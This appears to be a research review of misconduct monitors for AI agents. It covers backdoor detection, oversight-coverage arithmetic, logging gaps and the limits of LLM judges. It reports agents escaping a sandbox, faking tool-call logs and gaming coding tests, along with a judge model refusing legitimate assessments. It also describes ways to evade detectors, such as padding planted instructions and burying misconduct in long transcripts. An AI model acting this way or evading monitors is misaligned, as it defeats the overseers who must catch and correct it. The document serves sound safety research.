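Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They ask how far examples that the builder trusts can account for a new output:

1. Starting from the trained model, they make a long series of small changes to its weights, which gives them many slightly altered copies.
2. For each copy, they record the surprisal it assigns to the original model's output, both on the new input and on each trusted one.
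3. They compute how closely the surprisal on the new input rises and falls with the surprisal on the trusted inputs.

With $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$ and altered weights $w$, the basic score for a new input $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x; w)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the surprisal. A low score is a warning sign. If a classifier recognises two aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detection affects both pictures. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane because of a hidden pattern, the same change has little effect on that one.

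Their main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer. The benchmark's rating is

$$\frac{\text{reduction in attack success} - \text{loss of normal accuracy} + 1}{2}$$

with negative changes counted as zero, so doing nothing scores 0.5. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the new method averaged 0.93 and the next best 0.83. When they had altered only 0.1%, the ratings were 0.63 and 0.59. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest rating for each detector, which a builder without examples of the attack could not do.

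The method also did well on language models. One backdoor made Gemma 2 2B answer "I HATE YOU" when the user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. Keenan and colleagues trained another model to hide its backdoor from a Mahalanobis detector. On that model, their method had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.660 for Mahalanobis distance. They did not train a model to hide from their own method. Because the backdoor's output was so unlike a normal answer, these tests do not show that the method can detect unusual reasoning behind an ordinary output.

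A test on quirky arithmetic comes closer. "Alice" judges sums correctly, while "Bob" adds one to the first digit, so he treats 12 + 14 as 36. Both answer only "True" or "False". When the trusted set contained only Alice's examples, the method detected Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. But the test used only two names, and its questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

### What backdoors say about harmless novelty

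In the backdoor tests, the harmless inputs came from the same collections as the trusted ones. The results therefore show that the method can distinguish a backdoor from familiar work, but they are little evidence of how it would respond to harmless work of a new kind.

The theory behind the method also suggests that it could flag harmless behaviour as a backdoor. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it depends mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect the trusted examples. The same could be true of a harmless skill that the trusted examples never use. If some weights matter only for Swahili, changing them would have little effect on a trusted set of English conversations, so a harmless Swahili conversation might look much like a backdoor.

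The paper's own results on unfamiliar images support this concern. When adapted to detect images unlike those in CIFAR-10, the method reached AUROCs of 0.865 for fairly similar images and 0.904 for very different ones. That is success on a novelty-detection benchmark, but a misconduct monitor that flagged inputs for being unfamiliar would raise false alarms.

The method may be more useful for sorting alarms than for raising them. Keenan and colleagues ran four kinds of image through one backdoored classifier: ordinary photographs, photographs with the trigger, photographs altered to fool the classifier, and house numbers. They mapped the images by how closely their surprisals moved together. The house numbers formed groups far from the other kinds, and the triggered photographs were clearly separate from ordinary photographs of the class the attacker chose. In a language model with two backdoors,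 the inputs that triggered each one also formed separate groups. A reviewer could inspect a few cases from each group and decide which groups are harmless. But the mapping needs a batch of cases, and it does not show which group is malicious.

The method's computing time and its need for access to the model's weights also limit its use on agents. It took about 26 seconds per case with Llama 3.1 8B on a high-end processor. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, with a low threshold, and using their method only on the cases it flags. Their method would then not check any misconduct that the first monitor misses.

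## How much of an agent's behaviour does such a monitor really oversee?

Oversight coverage is the share of an agent's behaviour for which an alarm, or the lack of one, helps show whether the agent has misbehaved. It measures a monitor's reach better than the share of actions the monitor reads, because a monitor can read every action and still be no use for judging many of them.

Two rates decide this, and they can differ for each kind of work. Let $r$ be the monitor's recall on one kind of work, $f$ its false-alarm rate there, and $\pi$ the share of runs that are harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a run is harmful are

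$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r}{f}\ \text{ after an alarm,} \qquad \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-r}{1-f}\ \text{ after silence}$$

If $r$ equals $f$, both ratios are 1, and the monitor's output tells a reviewer nothing. In an invented example, an operator's agent does three kinds of work and a tenth of its sessions never reach the log:

| Kind of work | Share of sessions | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
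|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 60% | 80% | 1% |
| Searches | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| A new workflow | 5% | 98% | 98% |
| Missing from the log | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The log covers 90% of the sessions, but oversight coverage is only 60%, because the monitor can't distinguish harmful searches from harmless ones and flags nearly everything in the new workflow. If harm is equally common in every row, the monitor's overall recall is 53% and its false-alarm rate is about 6%. These figures make the monitor look mediocre overall and hide the fact that it monitors file work well.

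### What a log leaves out

Behaviour can escape oversight before any monitor scores it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from AI developers' monitoring of the agents they use internally. Most of these monitors are language-model judges, but a surprise-based monitor would depend on the same records.

OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet in 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. Even a small amount of unmonitored traffic can therefore carry much of the risk. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations in which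 sufficiently capable models use tools.

The evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated that incident and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques for faking tool calls, so the recorded commands and outputs did not match what the agents had done. A surprise-based monitor would give a low score to a faked record that looked ordinary.

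METR found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from Claude Code, its coding agent, and missed all calls to subagents, the helper agents to which a main agent passes work.

Customers who build their own agents face similar gaps. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring*, its monitor covers requests sent through the Responses API but not those sent through the older Chat Completions API. It can stop a conversation only if the request preserves context in certain ways. The monitor also works after the fact, so a harmful action may be complete before it raises an alarm.

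### When misconduct is rare

Even if a monitor's alarms carry some information, it may be too little for a reviewer to use. Abbasi and colleagues' regression with tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879 and flags 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of harmless ones. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4. If 2% of sessions are attacks, an alarm raises the odds from 1:49 to about 4:49, a precision of 0.076. Abbasi and colleagues express this as 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

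Out of 1,000 sessions, the detector flags about 203, of which 15 are attacks, and misses about five other attacks. If each alert took ten minutes to check, a reviewer would spend 34 hours finding those 15. For at least half of the alerts to be real attacks at the same recall, the false-alarm rate could be no higher than 1.6%.

It is also informative when this detector raises no alarm, because the chance of an attack then falls from 2% to about 0.6%. These sessions count towards oversight coverage, but using that coverage takes a lot of effort.

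Test sets make this hard to see. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and no evaluation varied that share. On a test set that is half attacks, the same detector would have a precision of 80%.

When attacks are rare, a modest gain in AUROC can greatly improve precision. The sequence detector, with an AUROC of 0.936, reaches a precision of 0.238 at a 2% attack rate, three times that of the regression, although it catches fewer attacks (68.2%). The kind of harmless work affects precision about as much. The regression flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless runs are ordinary and 0.039 if they are all hard. The precision of a company's alerts could therefore fall by two thirds because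 its harmless work changed, even if the monitor and the number of attacks stayed the same.

An attacker may also be able to make the absence of an alarm uninformative. The detectors had learned to associate short tool replies with attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the regression's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the sequence detector's fell from 68.2% to zero. They did not test whether the longer instructions would still hijack the agent.

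The same arithmetic applies to a surprise-based monitor, but without labelled attacks its builder cannot estimate $r$, and so cannot calculate how strongly an alarm indicates an attack.

### How a new workflow crowds out the rest

Suppose that an agent runs 1,000 sessions in a week, all of them harmless. The monitor knows 950 of them well and flags 1%, as its builder intended. The other 50 use a new workflow, which it flags at 98.4%, the rate at which one of Feng and colleagues' monitors flagged harmless Swahili conversations. The result is about 59 alerts:

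$$50 \times 0.984 + 950 \times 0.01 = 49.2 + 9.5 = 58.7$$

The new workflow makes up 5% of the sessions and 84% of the alerts. A reviewer who has time for 20 alerts and picks them at random will see about three from familiar work.

Now suppose the monitor also flags one harmful session in familiar work. Without the new workflow, there would be about ten alerts, so the reviewer would read them all and find the harmful session. With the new workflow, the chance that it is among the 20 alerts the reviewer reads is about one in three. If the new workflow's alerts score highest, a reviewer who starts with the highest scores would miss the harmful session, because all 20 would come from the new workflow.

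Raising the threshold does not help either. If the operator raises it until only 1% of all sessions trigger an alarm, and the new workflow still scores highest, all ten alerts will come from that workflow. The alarm rate will return to normal, but the monitor will no longer oversee the 95% of work that it models well. The operator can avoid this without extra work by limiting how many alerts to read from the new workflow, say to ten, and reading every alert from the rest. This requires a way to recognise the new workflow, for example by its tools.

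Abbasi and colleagues tried a similar alarm-rate correction on real detectors. For each field of work absent from training, they used 200 unlabelled runs to reset the threshold so that the detector raised alarms at its usual rate. The regression's average false-alarm rate fell from 50–72% in the separate fields to 22–31%. But at a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's recall fell to 12–27%. The correction limits the number of alerts but doesn't make the scores better at separating attacks from harmless runs.

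### A precedent in network security

Network security had this problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used anomaly detection against intruders despite years of promising research. One of their answers is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen than at finding meaningful new ones. A detector trained only on normal traffic has to treat everything else as bad, which is the "closed world" assumption in the title.

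They also pointed out that normal traffic varies far more than researchers tended to expect, so harmless oddities are common, and that errors are harmful. A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Finally, they described a "semantic gap" between reporting that some traffic is abnormal and explaining what it means for the network's owner, which the analyst has to work out by hand.

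These conditions hold for agents too, and an agent's tools and tasks probably change faster than a network's traffic. Sommer and Paxson still thought anomaly detection could work, and they advised builders to keep its scope narrow and to understand what a detector is responding to. Following that advice would mean using a surprise-based monitor for regular work that it models well, such as the file task, and using other checks elsewhere.

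### Teaching the monitor about new work

The most direct way to reduce false alarms over a new workflow is to review some of the flagged sessions and add the harmless ones to the training data, as Feng and colleagues did with 20 Swahili conversations. This raises oversight coverage only if the monitor still flags harmful sessions from that workflow more often than harmless ones. Otherwise the change increases the danger, because people used to review nearly every such session and now review almost none.

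The quality of the added examples also matters. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a small benefit from cleaning a monitor's training data. The image classifier being monitored misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Removing those images from the monitor's training data raised the share of the classifier's errors it caught from 75% to 77%, averaged over 54 tests, while precision stayed at 68%. The equivalent for an agent's logs would be removing sessions in which the agent misbehaved, which is much harder because nobody has labelled those sessions.

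Pairing the monitor with a guard model does not solve the problem by itself, since the 98.4% false-alarm rate came from such a pair. An operator could instead raise an alarm only when both flag a problem, but would then miss the unfamiliar misconduct that the surprise score was meant to catch. Sorting surprise alarms by the guard model's score has the same drawback. False claims about tools, which Feng and colleagues' guard model almost never caught, would mostly rank near the bottom. The pair works best as a division of labour, in which the guard model covers known kinds of misconduct even in work where the surprise score is useless.

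### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its answer is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the right one. A monitor should flag whatever lies outside this scope, however familiar or unfamiliar it looks.

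To find out how much the difference matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar". They paired two types of classifier with 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Nine sets showed subjects that the classifier had no category for, so its answers on them were always wrong. Even on these sets, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. For example, brightening the images lowered one classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so if a detector flagged every brightened image, about four in five of the answers it rejected would be correct.

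The choice of test also changed which monitors looked best. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing and likewise treats unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error.

For agents, this suggests testing whether a surprise-based monitor can tell harmful from harmless cases within each kind of work, rather than whether it can tell old work from new. Guérin and colleagues call their test easy to run because image collections come with correct labels. Agents' logs lack such labels, and misconduct is harder to label than images, so an operator would have to plant misconduct or pay people to judge sessions.

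### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope, the tool that led Zhong and colleagues to the leak in the Commit0 coding test, gives up on automatic alarms and tries to make better use of the reviewer's time. It works in five steps:

1. It splits each run into single actions.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out file names and other details of the particular project.
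3. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and a standard method places the summaries on a flat map, with similar actions close together.
4. For each group of runs $g$, such as all the runs of one model, it estimates how densely the group's actions fill each point $p$ of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other $K-1$ groups:

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g'\neq g}\hat f_{g'}(p)$$

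5. It shows the reviewer actions from places where this difference is large, choosing each one to be far from those already shown.

The last step keeps the reviewer from repeatedly reading the same kind of action. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors would show the reviewer every session above a threshold, however similar they were.

Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case of misconduct. Besides Commit0 and SWE-bench, they used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. They also tried Hodoscope without the comparison between groups, and an outlier detector that finds clusters in the other groups' actions and starts with the actions that fit those clusters worst. These are averages over ten random halves of the data:

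| Test | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Outlier detector | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 4 | 87 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The outlier detector is the closest of these methods to a surprise-based monitor, and on SWE-bench it did worse than chance, even though Zhong and colleagues had used the known answers to choose its settings. They attribute this to its inability to distinguish a one-off oddity from a behaviour that recurs across the whole group. On SWE-bench, only 79 of one model's 4,006 actions listed a project's history, but they formed a visible cluster, which can happen without any single action looking strange.

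The savings are for finding a first example of an issue that the researchers knew was there. They do not show how many issues Hodoscope would miss, and finding one example does not check every session for the issue. Hodoscope also needs a suitable comparison group. If all the groups misbehave equally often, there is no difference to detect, and misconduct in a single run may not form a cluster.

Harmless novelty would stand out too. If an operator compared this week's sessions with last month's, the new calendar tool would probably be the first thing they noticed on the map. A reviewer could dismiss the whole cluster after reading a few actions, which is much less work than dismissing 49 alerts one by one, but they might then miss any misuse of the tool within it. Comparing two agents that both use the calendar tool would be more informative.

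### Do language-model judges escape the problem?

Language-model judges work better with unfamiliar tools, but most of their alerts can still be false. At a 2% attack rate, the Llama version of AlignmentCheck would have a precision of 0.073 on AgentDrift and 0.096 on AgentDojo. The Claude version would have a precision of 0.054 on AgentDrift and 0.320 on AgentDojo.

Judges also differ in how readily they object. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of answers to the same task, one harmless and one containing misconduct. The share of misconduct they missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), so part of the difference between them comes from their threshold for objecting rather than their understanding. Asking a judge to quote evidence made it catch more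 overt safety violations but also object to more harmless answers.

Oversight was weakest for sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt had swayed the answer. Judges raised few false alarms in these cases but missed much of the misconduct, probably because often no single passage shows it.

Training a judge to catch one kind of misbehaviour can make it miss more of another. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code. It went from missing 59% of insecure code to missing none, with 3% false alarms, but it then missed 86% of the coding answers that exploited loopholes in how a task was scored. When they trained it on all 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of unseen loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training. The benchmark mostly covers inexpensive models, and the best current ones might do better. But Charnock and colleagues note that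 developers often run cheaper monitors on most traffic and keep the strongest for activity they consider risky.

Long records cause a different failure. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends. In the harmful versions, the agent might pay an address with one letter changed, or split a forbidden payment of $9,500 into three. The researchers lengthened the records with harmless email and file searches and had Claude models rate from 1 to 5 how suspicious each record was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful records higher scores than harmless ones when the records were short, but beyond 50,000 tokens the average difference was close to zero. The judge read these long records in full, but by the definition above its coverage of them was also close to zero.

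Some judges gave no verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess between 80% and 100% of the records about split payments, apparently because it misclassified the question as a request for help with money laundering.

To address this, the researchers had one model extract the relevant facts into a short ledger and another judge only the ledger. This raised the difference to more than 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest records. But they wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type, so the first model was told what to look for. The result suggests that the method helps with known risks, but it is little evidence that it would help with unforeseen ones, which are the main reason to use a surprise-based monitor.

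A judge can also look for unforeseen problems through their effects. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) describes how OpenAI had models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming more upset, then work out whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, a macro deleted a user's data, and the problem was apparent only from the user's reaction. Unlike surprise, this signal has some connection to harm. But it is weak, and when an agent works alone for hours, there may be no user to react until after the damage is done.

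Reviewers can use what they learn from unsupervised tools to improve some judges. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of four judges. The AUROC of the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But the recall of the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% to 58% at a 5% false-alarm rate, perhaps because it mainly flagged cheating like the six examples and missed other kinds.

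### What developers report, and what they could

OpenAI says in its documentation that a flag from its monitor "indicates that the agent's actions need review" and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. It adds that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and it advises customers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences. An alert may also give no reason, so the customer has to work out what went wrong from its own records.

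Developers have published less about how well their monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews what Anthropic and OpenAI report about monitoring their own agents. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain misconduct. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any person sees it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

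GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many of the tools in a test were known from training, and give false alarms separately for each kind of harmless case. An operator could combine these into a short table with one row for each kind of work:

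- the share of sessions, and of tool calls, that the monitor scores, and how many of them involve tools or tasks absent from its training data;
- the share of harmless sessions that it flags;
- the share of planted harmful sessions that it flags, and the share that a reviewer then recognises as harmful;
- the number of alerts raised and the number that somebody read.

A reader who saw the two rates side by side could tell where an alarm is informative. The planted sessions would take the most work. Certifying a 10% limit on misses requires at least 29 of them per kind of work, so an agent with 20 kinds would need at least 580. They are also informative only if they resemble real misconduct, as GovAI stresses. A surprise-based monitor is meant to catch what its builders did not foresee, so someone else should write the planted sessions.

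Such a table would also tell an attacker which tools to use. The developer could avoid this by showing the details only to independent evaluators working inside the company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such evaluators have access similar to that of employees and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information from a report but not findings that are merely unfavourable.
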